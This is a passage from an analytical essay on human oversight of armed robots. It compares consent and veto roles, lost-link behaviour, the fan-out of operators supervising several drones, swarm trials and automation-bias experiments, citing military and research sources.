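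Slow threats can also leave the operator too little time if there are enough of them. A propeller-driven attack drone might fly at 50 meters per second, which on the same assumptions gives the operator about 350 seconds. If 40 such drones arrive together, the operator has less than nine seconds for each. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is a response to this problem. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on the war in Ukraine, the Octopus is meant to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules that people have set beforehand. The United States exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review for the same reason. The argument is convincing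 when everything in that part of the sky is an enemy drone, but less so when airliners or friendly aircraft might be there too.

### Consent and veto against the same deadline

Deciding whether to veto an attack takes the operator as long as deciding whether to approve it, because the evidence and the question are the same. Suppose the operator has 12 seconds but needs 20 to establish whether a radar contact is a missile or an airliner. A system that requires consent does not fire, so a missile would get through, while one that fires unless vetoed would destroy an airliner. An operator who needs only 10 seconds can reach the right answer in either role. A designer who switches from consent to veto because people are too slow therefore changes only what happens when time runs out.

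Consent and veto are also adjacent levels on the ten-level scale of automation in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory that adapted the scale from earlier research. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting on it. From level seven up, the computer acts first, and the person finds out afterward or not at all.

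A veto can even leave less time than consent, depending on how the designer sets the deadline. If the system fires as soon as it has classified the target, the operator can intervene only during the interceptor's flight, and only if the interceptor can abort. In the example above, an interceptor fired that early would meet the faster missile after about eight seconds and the slower one after about 14. Subtracting a second for the link leaves roughly seven and 13 seconds for judgment, compared with 12 and 52 if the system waited for consent. If the system instead signals that it will fire and then waits for a fixed period, the wait uses up part of the available time. A 30-second wait would be short enough for the slower missile, but the faster one would hit the ship before the wait ended. An operator who recognized the threat after five seconds would also have to wait out the other 25, unless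 the console also had a button to fire at once.

In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO air power center, Cowen and Williams (2021) prefer consent because it keeps the operator actively engaged. They make an exception when there is almost no time to decide, as may be the case with hypersonic weapons. They also worry about "brittle" automation, which works well until it suddenly fails and leaves the operator with a crisis and no time to understand it.

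Cowen and Williams give the example of an uncrewed boat that has to hold its position in a strong current. If the boat slows down, the software increases engine power. The cause may be the current or seaweed around the propeller, which the boat's sensors can't inspect. If the software compensates without alerting anyone, the operator learns of the problem only when the engine reaches its limit and the boat drifts away. If the display shows power rising steadily for no obvious reason, the operator may have several minutes to investigate. Cowen and Williams suggest exploring this approach, which they call graceful degradation, but offer no test results. The idea is still sensible, because an earlier warning gives the operator more time, just as a longer-range radar does.

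### When the link fails

Consent and veto both depend on a working link between the operator and the robot, and an enemy can choose when to jam it. When the link is jammed, a robot that needs consent holds its fire, but one that the operator can only veto keeps attacking. Jamming therefore turns a human-on-the-loop weapon into a human-out-of-the-loop weapon.

Designers can prevent this by making permission to attack expire unless the operator's console renews it every few seconds. The robot then holds its fire once the signals stop. But the enemy can then keep it from attacking by jamming the link, which may be much cheaper than shooting it down. Designers have to decide before the mission what a robot will do without a link. The main options are to hold fire and wait, return to base, continue to a target a person has already approved, or select a target by itself.

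Holding fire is the safest option for bystanders. A ground robot could wait for hours, but a small drone may have only 10 or 20 minutes of battery, and a robot that stays in one place is easy to hit. Returning to base saves the robot but ends its mission, and it can be difficult if the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation. A drone that flies straight home may also show the enemy where its crew is. This is a serious danger in Ukraine, where Russia's Rubicon unit has inflicted heavy losses well behind the front. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week.

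If a weapon loses its connection and continues to a target that a person approved, the attack still follows from a human decision. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a target the operator had selected even after the connection failed, according to Just Security. Operators otherwise largely piloted the weapon themselves and gave up control only for the final dive, so any delay between their last look at the target and the impact would have been short.

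Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airfields, relied on the same principle. According to Just Security, once operators had chosen the target groups, a drone that lost its signal could correct its course, use computer vision to identify and prioritize targets, and detonate on impact. The drawback is that the approval gets older as the drone flies. This was a small problem at an airfield, because a parked bomber rarely moves within a few minutes and is hard to mistake for anything else. With the scattered tanks, the approval might be useless by the time the drones arrived. Software that prioritizes targets also takes over part of the choice, since the operator approved a group and the drone may have selected which aircraft in it to hit.

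The last option is to let the robot find its own target. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. According to Just Security, its sensors and software let it operate where jamming blocks radio control, and it can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. Jamming can't disarm such a weapon or send it home. But if the software mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, nobody can stop the attack, and Russian commanders may never find out what it hit. The evidence about the V2U comes largely from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and it concerns what the munition can do, not how often Russian units let it choose targets alone. The Cipher Brief states that full autonomy is still rare in Ukraine. Most of the autonomy in use there guides a weapon in the last part of its flight, navigates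 through jamming or avoids collisions.

Once they lose their signal, a Spiderweb drone and a V2U may look the same to someone on the ground, since both fly on without instructions and explode when they reach a target. But only the V2U is supposed to be able to attack a target that no person chose.

A fifth approach is to maintain the link between operator and robot. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a test in Oklahoma by the American company Shield AI. A V-BAT drone flew high as a relay and passed updated tasks to faster Hornet attack drones whose direct signal from the ground was subject to jamming. Such a relay could carry an operator's veto. In the test, however, Shield AI's software also recalculated routes and reassigned targets among the drones without human involvement, so the better link did not necessarily mean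 closer supervision. These are the company's own claims, reported secondhand.

### Fan-out

Armed forces want each operator to control more robots, partly because they are short of people. The Cipher Brief puts Ukrainian frontline units at 50 to 60 percent of their authorized strength, with some as low as 30 percent. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can supervise without their performance falling below a set level.

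The usual estimate uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below that level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up again. The formula is:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a robot can go 90 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of it, the fan-out is 90 ÷ 15 + 1, or seven robots. After attending to the first robot, the operator has 90 seconds to attend to the six others for 15 seconds each, and gets back to the first when it needs attention again.

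This works only if the operator notices every problem immediately and always gets to the next robot's problem on time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that robots often have to wait, and added the waiting time to the interaction time. If each robot waits 15 seconds for the operator's attention, the operator can handle 90 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 4 robots.

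The revised formula also changes which improvements are worth making. In the original version, either doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time raises the fan-out from 7 to 13. With a 15-second wait, doubling the neglect time raises it from 4 to 7, but halving the interaction time raises it only to 5, because a quicker control panel does not shorten the wait.

Robots wait mainly because the operator is busy with another robot, which creates a queue, or has not noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay in a simulation in which 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four identical drones on a mission against air defenses. The drones flew planned routes, and the operators had to reroute them when threats or targets changed.

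The participants worked in four groups of three, each with different software. The first group had a table of targets and times. The second saw the schedule as a colored timeline, and the third had the timeline plus warnings about busy periods and suggestions for rescheduling. The fourth group's software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

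Failure to notice a problem caused an average delay of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queuing. When the researchers put the waits from the busier of two test sessions into the formula, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by 36 percent for the group with the veto and by as much as 67 percent with other software. The veto group's software had taken over the routine work of arming and firing, but the operators still had to notice when a plan had gone wrong.

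The group with rescheduling suggestions had particular difficulty. They kept trying to perfect the schedule, lost track of the drones, and did not effectively control even the four they had. Computer help can therefore use up attention as well as save it.

The percentages are not very reliable. Each version of the software had only three users, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. The researchers also counted a problem as unnoticed whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, but some of those operators may have seen the problem and been thinking about it. It would be a mistake to apply the 36 percent figure to a real weapon, though the finding that a veto doesn't remove the waiting is plausible for other reasons.

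### What the formula leaves out

Cummings and Mitchell present even their revised formula as an upper limit, not a forecast. It treats the robots as identical and independent, but drones and ground vehicles in a mixed force would have different neglect times, and one robot may rely on another for its radio link. An operator who switches between robots also needs time to recall what each one was doing, and the researchers could not measure that time separately.

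The original formula also leaves the operator no spare time. With the example's seven robots, the operator is busy for all 105 seconds of each cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Five robots would occupy the operator for 71 percent of the cycle and four for 57 percent, so this limit alone would reduce the number to four or five, even without any waiting.

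The formula also uses averages, but robots on the same mission tend to need attention at the same time. Suppose seven drones reach a target area together and each needs a 15-second decision about whether to attack. The last drone would wait 90 seconds. If each target is in view for only 30 seconds, the operator can judge two of the seven. The formula would still give a fan-out of seven, because it does not account for how the decisions are spread over time.

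Fan-out can be even more misleading for weapons that the operator can only veto. A robot that proceeds when nobody responds may never fall below the required level of performance, so its neglect time could be very long and its fan-out enormous. But that fan-out would measure how many robots can keep operating, not how many attacks a person can examine. Suppose each robot announces one attack every five minutes, and a proper check takes 15 seconds. With 20 robots, checking takes all of the operator's time. With 30, at least a third of the attacks go ahead unchecked, even though the console may still show a supervisor on duty and a working veto button.

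### Numbers from simulations and swarm trials

Estimates from simulations vary widely. Cummings and Mitchell cite experiments in which one person controlled between one and 12 aircraft, or between one and eight ground vehicles. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, operators redirected missiles while answering messages, and could manage 16 before their performance declined, close to the 17 aircraft that air traffic controllers can handle well. The missile operators often settled for a missile that was good enough when a better one was available. Chen and colleagues add that the number generally falls as the operator has to do more by hand. This fits the formula, because manual control shortens the neglect time and lengthens the interaction time.

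The largest numbers of robots come from trials in which one person commanded a swarm. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a series of exercises with swarms of small robots in mock towns at US Army training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied one team in the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size. The team's swarms had up to 139 aircraft and 44 ground vehicles, plus simulated ones, though the main days of measurement used about 80 to 90 physical robots. The commander wore a virtual reality headset and worked from a room with no view of the swarm.

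The commander released the team's prewritten mission plan in stages and added orders, such as to survey a particular building, rather than steering each robot. Software could choose nearby robots with the right equipment for each order, and the robots planned their own routes and could swap places when batteries ran low. The formula therefore applies to groups of robots. If an order takes 15 seconds whether it goes to one robot or to 25, an operator with a fan-out of four could supervise 100 robots in four groups of 25. The team also did much of the human work before the mission, when there was no time pressure.

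To see whether the commanders were overloaded, the researchers recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and estimated their total workload every five seconds. The estimate indicated overload in 3.2 percent of 12,181 readings, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so instead of measuring visual workload, the researchers used an average value from a model. That part of the estimate would therefore have missed a minute of visual overload, even though the commanders worked largely by looking at a display. The noise meter also kept failing.

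There are other reasons to be cautious about the answer. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours every week. Other team members watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and ran the computer that passed on the orders, so operating the swarm took far more than one person. The robots also sometimes lost contact because their link to the base station needed a clear line of sight.

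The trial differed most from armed combat in how the robots identified targets. Printed tags, similar to barcodes, represented enemies, civilians and bombs. A robot read each tag and looked it up in a table, which identified the object and triggered the response. Something tagged as an enemy therefore could not turn out to be a farmer with a spade. Adams and colleagues provide good evidence that one trained person can direct a swarm of 100 robots around a town, but very little evidence that the same person could decide whether each of the robots' attacks was justified.

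Companies and armed forces have since shown many more systems of this kind. In January 2025, Sweden unveiled a swarm intended to work with ground troops. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) described a video of ten quadcopters sending pictures back to operators from above a snowy forest. The French company Thales has started flight trials of a system intended to put a swarm under one operator (Aviation Week, *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*). An Israeli manufacturer says it has already demonstrated one operator controlling several aircraft (Aviation Week, *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*). In November, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reported that the US Army had included coordinated drone strikes and uncrewed ground vehicles in a live-fire demonstration there.

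The Pentagon's own program is more ambitious. In January 2026, it offered $100 million in prizes for software to task and coordinate autonomous vehicles "at the fleet level", according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG launch autonomous vehicle orchestrator prize challenge*. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that the program had moved forward by November 19. The software is supposed to reduce the operator's workload and let one person direct different kinds of vehicle in several domains, such as air and sea. A successful demonstration would show that one person can send tasks to a large fleet, but it would show how many mistaken attacks that person could catch only if the testers deliberately included some.

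For target lists, the relevant number is how many proposals people must check. Ukraine's Avengers software analyzes video from drones and cameras, and The Cipher Brief reports that it can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. The software does not fire weapons, and people still validate the targets and decide where to use scarce munitions. The article warns that exhausted analysts may approve recommendations they can't really evaluate.

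At full volume, the software would produce a target about every 50 seconds, day and night, or about 12,000 a week. Checking each one for two minutes would take 400 hours, which is a week's work for ten people on 40-hour weeks. A single analyst working 50 hours would have only 15 seconds per target. Human review is therefore feasible at this volume if commanders assign enough reviewers. But targets come in bursts, so a staff that can handle the weekly average may still fall behind during an offensive. The Cipher Brief recommends limiting the number of priority alerts each person receives in a given period. This would preserve the time for each check, but some real targets would have to wait during the heaviest fighting, and a few would probably escape.

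## How well people perform as approvers and as monitors

Limiting the number of alerts gives reviewers time to check each one properly, but people with enough time still approve bad recommendations and overlook failures. An approver, who is in the loop, may start approving out of habit, while a monitor, who is on the loop, may stop paying attention, lose track of what the robot is doing, and step in too late.

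Both problems can involve automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, and errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Approvers mostly risk errors of commission, while monitors mostly risk errors of omission. Researchers have tested both roles in experiments, but mainly with students, cadets or members of the public, and nearly always in simulations.

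### Approvers who follow wrong advice

More accurate software can make an approver less careful. If software proposes 200 targets in a week and two are wrong, an operator who approves all 200 without checking them will be right 99 percent of the time and may never learn about the two mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

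In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated system while also answering messages. The aid improved their performance on both tasks, but about half of them followed it when its diagnosis was wrong.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found even more deference in a simulation of drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which one it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it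 could be wrong, but they did not know its advice was random.

In a laboratory experiment with 135 people and an online experiment with 423, participants decided whether to kill and then heard from a robot. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in 61.9 percent of cases in the laboratory and 66.7 percent online. In the laboratory, they had identified 72 percent of targets correctly before hearing from the robot, but only 54 percent after it disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65 percent to 41 percent. Results differed little between a life-size humanoid robot, a projection on a screen, and a plain machine that displayed text. Participants were more willing to change their minds about an enemy than about civilians.

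These numbers probably reflect uncertainty more than anything particular to machines. Those who gave in to the robot had been about 50 percent confident in their first answer, compared with about 66 percent for those who held out. Participants could not look at the marked image again, ask a colleague or wait for a better view, so it was not foolish to take advice from a partner that supposedly processes images. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they call for tests with trained personnel. They also suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's recommendation. But their participants had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its opinion, so this may not be enough by itself.

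*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, which were partly hidden. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

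Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. After advice from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of switching, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who have learned enough to trust a technology but not to see its limits. They may be right, but switching was not necessarily a mistake, since half of the possible switches were to the correct answer. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, where guessing would have produced 2.5, and anyone who was guessing had nothing to lose by taking advice.

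In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in 8.3 percent of trials and the public in 18.2 percent, by the researchers' adjusted estimates. As a share of all trials, including those with correct advice, the figures were 3.9 percent and 9.0 percent. The cadets also used advice sensibly, switching their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether a person or a machine, was said to be well tested.

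Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin accept that their experiment can't prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against 52 percent for the public. The researchers adjusted for this, but the two groups also took the test three years apart. The cadets were not yet officers and spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey, so the results are weak evidence of how a tired crew would perform at the end of a night shift.

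The same experiment probably overstates how often people reject good advice. The reported rate was about 45 percent in both groups, far higher than the rate of accepting bad advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and an AI adviser in four of every nine rounds, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice, and the researchers counted 516. They therefore seem to have included nearly all such trials, even those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's own correct answer, and to have counted keeping that answer as rejecting the advice.

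People defer to human advisers as well as to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with an assistant for three months, 41 with a humanoid robot and 21 with a human. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. When the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, at the expense of civilians, 20 of the 41 with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When it then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The study had no comparison group that answered again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. Still, the almost identical rates for robot and human assistants suggest that replacing targeting software with a human analyst would not automatically make the approver more independent.

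### Monitors who step in late

Monitors need situation awareness, which is psychologists' term for noticing what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. This is hard to maintain while watching a machine that nearly always works. Chen and colleagues point out that when a computer makes every decision, the supervisor's job becomes a vigilance task (a long wait for a rare event), and people grow complacent.

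In a 1995 experiment by the human factors researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, software that applies a set of rules, and the system then stopped working. Those with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the change from working on the problem to passively watching. Such a delay might not matter to someone rerouting a patrol robot, but it could easily use up the 12 seconds that a ship's crew have to judge a fast missile.

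Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found a similar trade-off in a simulated control task. Participants benefited most when the computer carried out decisions, but only while the system worked normally. After a failure, participants who had not been carrying out decisions themselves had more trouble recovering.

Longer periods of watching can also erode skills. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army guide to automation in air defense, name skill decay and the loss of situation awareness as the two main problems when operators become supervisors. An operator who has not identified an aircraft by hand for six months will probably be bad at it on the day the software fails. In the fault-diagnosis experiment, participants with the most automation did worse when they had to return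 to manual work, which provides some support for the claim that skills decay.

Drivers of partly automated cars provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which the driver had been watching a movie and ignored several alerts. US safety regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. Military operators have more training and usually a colleague in the room, and crash reports can't show how often drivers intervened in time. But these drivers had a strong reason to pay attention, because their own lives were at risk.

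Even monitors who are paying attention may intervene badly. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied 27 people who supervised a tracked robot as it explored simulated tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some experience of AI or robotics, and five were experienced. Each watched four recorded missions in which the robot got stuck or chose a poor route, and could intervene once per mission by giving it a new destination. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much of the tunnel the robot would explore.

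Novices intervened significantly earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stopped moving, while more skilled supervisors gave it time to free itself. Robots explored significantly more after help from the experienced and intermediate groups than alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one of the four missions, the robot did better alone than with human help. Novices were still about as confident as the experienced group (7.0 out of 10 against 6.8), though only 19 of the 27 people answered that question.

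This result doesn't justify waiting when the robot is armed. If a novice interrupts an exploring robot too early, the robot loses some time, but if a supervisor waits to see whether an armed robot will correct its own mistake, someone may die. The tunnel experiment also didn't test vigilance, because participants knew that the robot might need them. Most said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. That would make monitoring easier, but a robot is unlikely to ask when it has mistaken a spade for a rifle with high confidence.

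### Consent against veto

Few experiments have compared consent and veto directly, and their results conflict. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 people supervise one, two or four simulated drones under manual control, consent and veto. Consent had some clear performance advantages over the other two.

An experiment with a simulated ground robot favored the veto. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes it in a review of research for the US Army. The robot drove through streets where pedestrians crossed its path, and software chose its actions, such as stopping or continuing. The software followed rules of engagement, the orders that set out what soldiers may do, and its choices were right either 60 or 90 percent of the time. In one condition it acted alone, in another it stopped the robot and waited for a person's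 consent, and in the third, the veto condition, it went ahead unless a person overrode it.

People with a veto made significantly better decisions overall than people who had to consent, and did better than the software alone. They mostly let the software work when it was right 90 percent of the time, and corrected many of its mistakes when it was right only 60 percent of the time. People who had to consent were more inclined to reject good suggestions from the reliable software, perhaps because they had to decide on every one. Participants trusted the consent system more than the fully autonomous one, although they performed worse with it. Asking operators which system they trust is therefore a poor way to choose a system.

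This counts against consent, but it has limited relevance to firing a weapon. The researchers scored whether each decision was correct, so needlessly stopping a robot and driving it toward a pedestrian can each count as one mistake. With a weapon, an operator might reasonably accept ten missed targets to avoid one attack on a civilian, and the second-guessing seen in the consent condition would then look much better. Barnes and colleagues also don't report how many people took part. One small experiment favors consent and another of unknown size favors the veto, so neither role has been shown to perform better in general.

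### Where joint control did better

An earlier experiment in the same Army program used model robots in a 1:35 scale model of an Iraqi city. It divided three tasks between person and machine: detecting a significant object and stopping the robot, identifying the object, and choosing a response under the rules of engagement. The table shows who did each task and how accurate detection was.

| | Manual | Autonomous | Joint |
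|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an object and stop | Person | Software | Software |
| Identify the object | Person | Software, but the person could override it | Person |
| Choose a response | Person | Software, but the person could override it | Software |
| Accuracy of detection | 37% | 67% | 58% |

The 37 percent figure is evidence that people who drive a robot by hand miss a lot of what appears in front of it. It isn't evidence against human control through approval or monitoring, because nobody in the experiment was approving or monitoring the detection of objects. The gap between 67 and 58 percent doesn't measure the effect of human judgment on detection either, because software did the detecting in both conditions.

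In this experiment, people and software working together identified objects better than either manual or autonomous control, except when the operator's workload was high. The software was best at choosing a response, and operators who overrode it could make things worse. The best arrangement was therefore for software to detect the object, a person to identify it, and software to apply the rules for responding. However, the researchers had written those rules, and a real decision about force would involve more judgment than looking up the right response.

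Another Army experiment, with software called RoboLeader, gave a similar but weaker result. Four robots had to trap a moving vehicle. When a person chose where the robots should end up and the software worked out how to get them there, the robots succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent when the software did everything. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

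Joint control does not always help. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, results were worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Two of the more successful arrangements gave the person and the software different parts of the job, whereas this one had them share a part. That might explain the difference, but three experiments with different tasks are weak evidence for a general rule.

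### Is human approval worthless?

An approval step can prevent some mistakes even though people often follow wrong advice. In the fault-diagnosis experiment, about half of the participants did not follow the wrong diagnosis. Suppose software proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 of them mistaken, and an approver catches half of the mistakes. The approver prevents ten wrongful attacks. If the approver also rejects 5 percent of the good proposals, 49 legitimate targets escape or are attacked later. Most commanders would probably accept that trade-off for attacks in a town, but they might not if the targets were incoming missiles.

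Even the very deferential participants studied by Holbrook and colleagues were slightly more accurate than the robot advising them. The robot gave random advice, so it would have been right 50 percent of the time. In the laboratory, participants were right about 72 percent of the time when the robot agreed with them and 54 percent when it disagreed, for an average of about 63 percent. The robot's advice made them less accurate, but they still did about 13 percentage points better than the robot would have alone. Online, the same calculation gives an average of about 53 percent, an improvement of only three points. To judge an approval step, we need to compare a machine that has an approver with a machine that acts alone. The usual reading instead compares people who have a bad adviser with people who have none.

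Approval is worthless if the approver knows nothing that the machine doesn't, or has no time to use what they know, but the approver may not be at fault. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a farmer after mistaking his spade for a rifle. If the image was so blurred that nobody could have told the difference, the operator lacked information, and a more skeptical operator would have had no better basis for deciding. If the image was clear but nine other requests were waiting, the problem was workload. If the operator didn't know that the software often confuses long, thin objects at dusk, the problem was training. We can attribute the mistake to automation bias only if the operator had a clear image, enough time and the right training.

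Most of the experiments mix these causes. Holbrook and colleagues gave people almost no information to check. The model-city experiment showed the effect of workload, since joint control lost its advantage when operators were busy. Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which airplane pilots under time pressure made faster but less accurate decisions because they didn't use all the available evidence. The tunnel experiment concerned skill. The easier rounds of the aircraft task probably come closest to measuring automation bias by itself, because the evidence was on the screen. The estimated error rates in those rounds were 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, which are serious for a weapon but far below the two-thirds reversal rate in the online drone simulation.

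Better information can also change which kind of machine error does more harm. Earlier research had found that frequent false alarms were worse than missed problems, because operators stopped believing the alarms, but a RoboLeader experiment found the opposite. Operators could check a false alarm with a quick look at a map, but when the software tended to miss problems, they had to keep watching the map and neglected their search for targets. Barnes and colleagues conclude that false alarms are tolerable if they are easy to check and not too numerous.

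Trained crews might do better or worse than the people in these experiments. They know their equipment and have practiced with it, which should help, but they also work long shifts, sometimes under fire, and may have an officer behind them who wants an answer. The best recent experiment with future officers measured only whether they followed wrong advice, not whether they would notice a problem the machine had missed, so it did not test them as monitors.

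Some evidence comes from soldiers who operate an automated weapon. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators of the Patriot air-defense system for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. The soldiers ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with eight points for the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9 points, and difficulty taking in and combining critical information averaged 5.6. Automation bias averaged 3.0, the second-lowest score.

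The ranking reflects soldiers' opinions, and people have trouble noticing their own biases. The warrant officers who specialize in the system were more worried about automation bias than the other soldiers, which suggests that the others may have underestimated it. The ranking is still a useful warning to a unit that investigates a wrong approval. If the unit assumes that the operator trusted the machine too much, it may tell its crews to be more skeptical when they mainly need to learn how the software classifies a target.

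## Choosing a human role for each decision in a mission

Neither consent nor a veto has performed better in general, so designers need to choose between them separately for each decision. They can do so in six steps:

1. List the decisions.
2. Note who has the information for each one: the software, the operator or somebody else.
3. Rate the harm from a wrong action and from a late one, and ask whether anyone could undo either.
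4. Check the time available, the operator's workload and the law.
5. Choose consent, a veto, or limits that a commander sets in advance.
6. Name the person who will hold the role.

Harm comes before time in this list so that a tight deadline doesn't lead designers to remove an approval step that the mission needs.

An invented example is a robot boat, armed with a machine gun, that guards a harbor used by warships, fishing boats and yachts. The robot patrols the entrance, looks for craft approaching at speed, and warns them off. An operator supervises it from a control room on shore.

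### Stages and levels

"Stop attackers" is too broad to be a single entry in the list of decisions, because it includes noticing a boat, judging it and shooting at it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. In the harbor, radar and a camera pick up a craft, software works out its course and labels it, a person or the software chooses whether to ignore it, warn it or shoot at it, and the siren sounds or the gun fires. Each stage can have a different amount of automation. The designer works through the stages separately for each action, since warning a yacht and shooting at it are different decisions even if they rely on the same radar picture. Ceasing fire and firing again also need their own entries.

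The ten-level scale of automation, with consent at level five and a veto at level six, goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of research on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the scale's later, widely copied form, the computer gives no help at level one. It offers a full list of options at level two, a short list at level three, and a single suggestion at level four. At level ten it acts and ignores the person.

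Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design mainly by its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. Their secondary criteria are the reliability of the automation and the risks of a wrong action. For an armed boat, it makes more sense to consider the risks first, because even an operator with a light workload and excellent awareness can't undo a shot.

A single autonomy level for a whole robot can be misleading. Suppose one harbor boat detects craft at level ten and fires at level five, while another detects at level five and fires at level ten. Both average 7.5, but only the first needs a person's approval to shoot. The numbers also change meaning from one scale to another. *USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft* (Drake, Gatlin and colleagues, 2022), a systems engineering project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reproduces four scales, with five,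 six, eight and ten levels. Level four on the ten-level scale means the computer only makes a suggestion, while level four on the car industry's scale, which runs from zero to five, means the computer is in control.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the engineer David Kaber later raised several objections to such frameworks, including that designers should not use some of the levels at all. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach, arguing that simpler or more elaborate versions of the model could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggest naming the functions along with the level,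 so that a system is described as having "level n" autonomy in functions x, y and z. This removes most of the ambiguity, but a designer should also write down what the robot does if nobody answers, because the label may not make that clear.

### Mixed levels on an uncrewed naval boat

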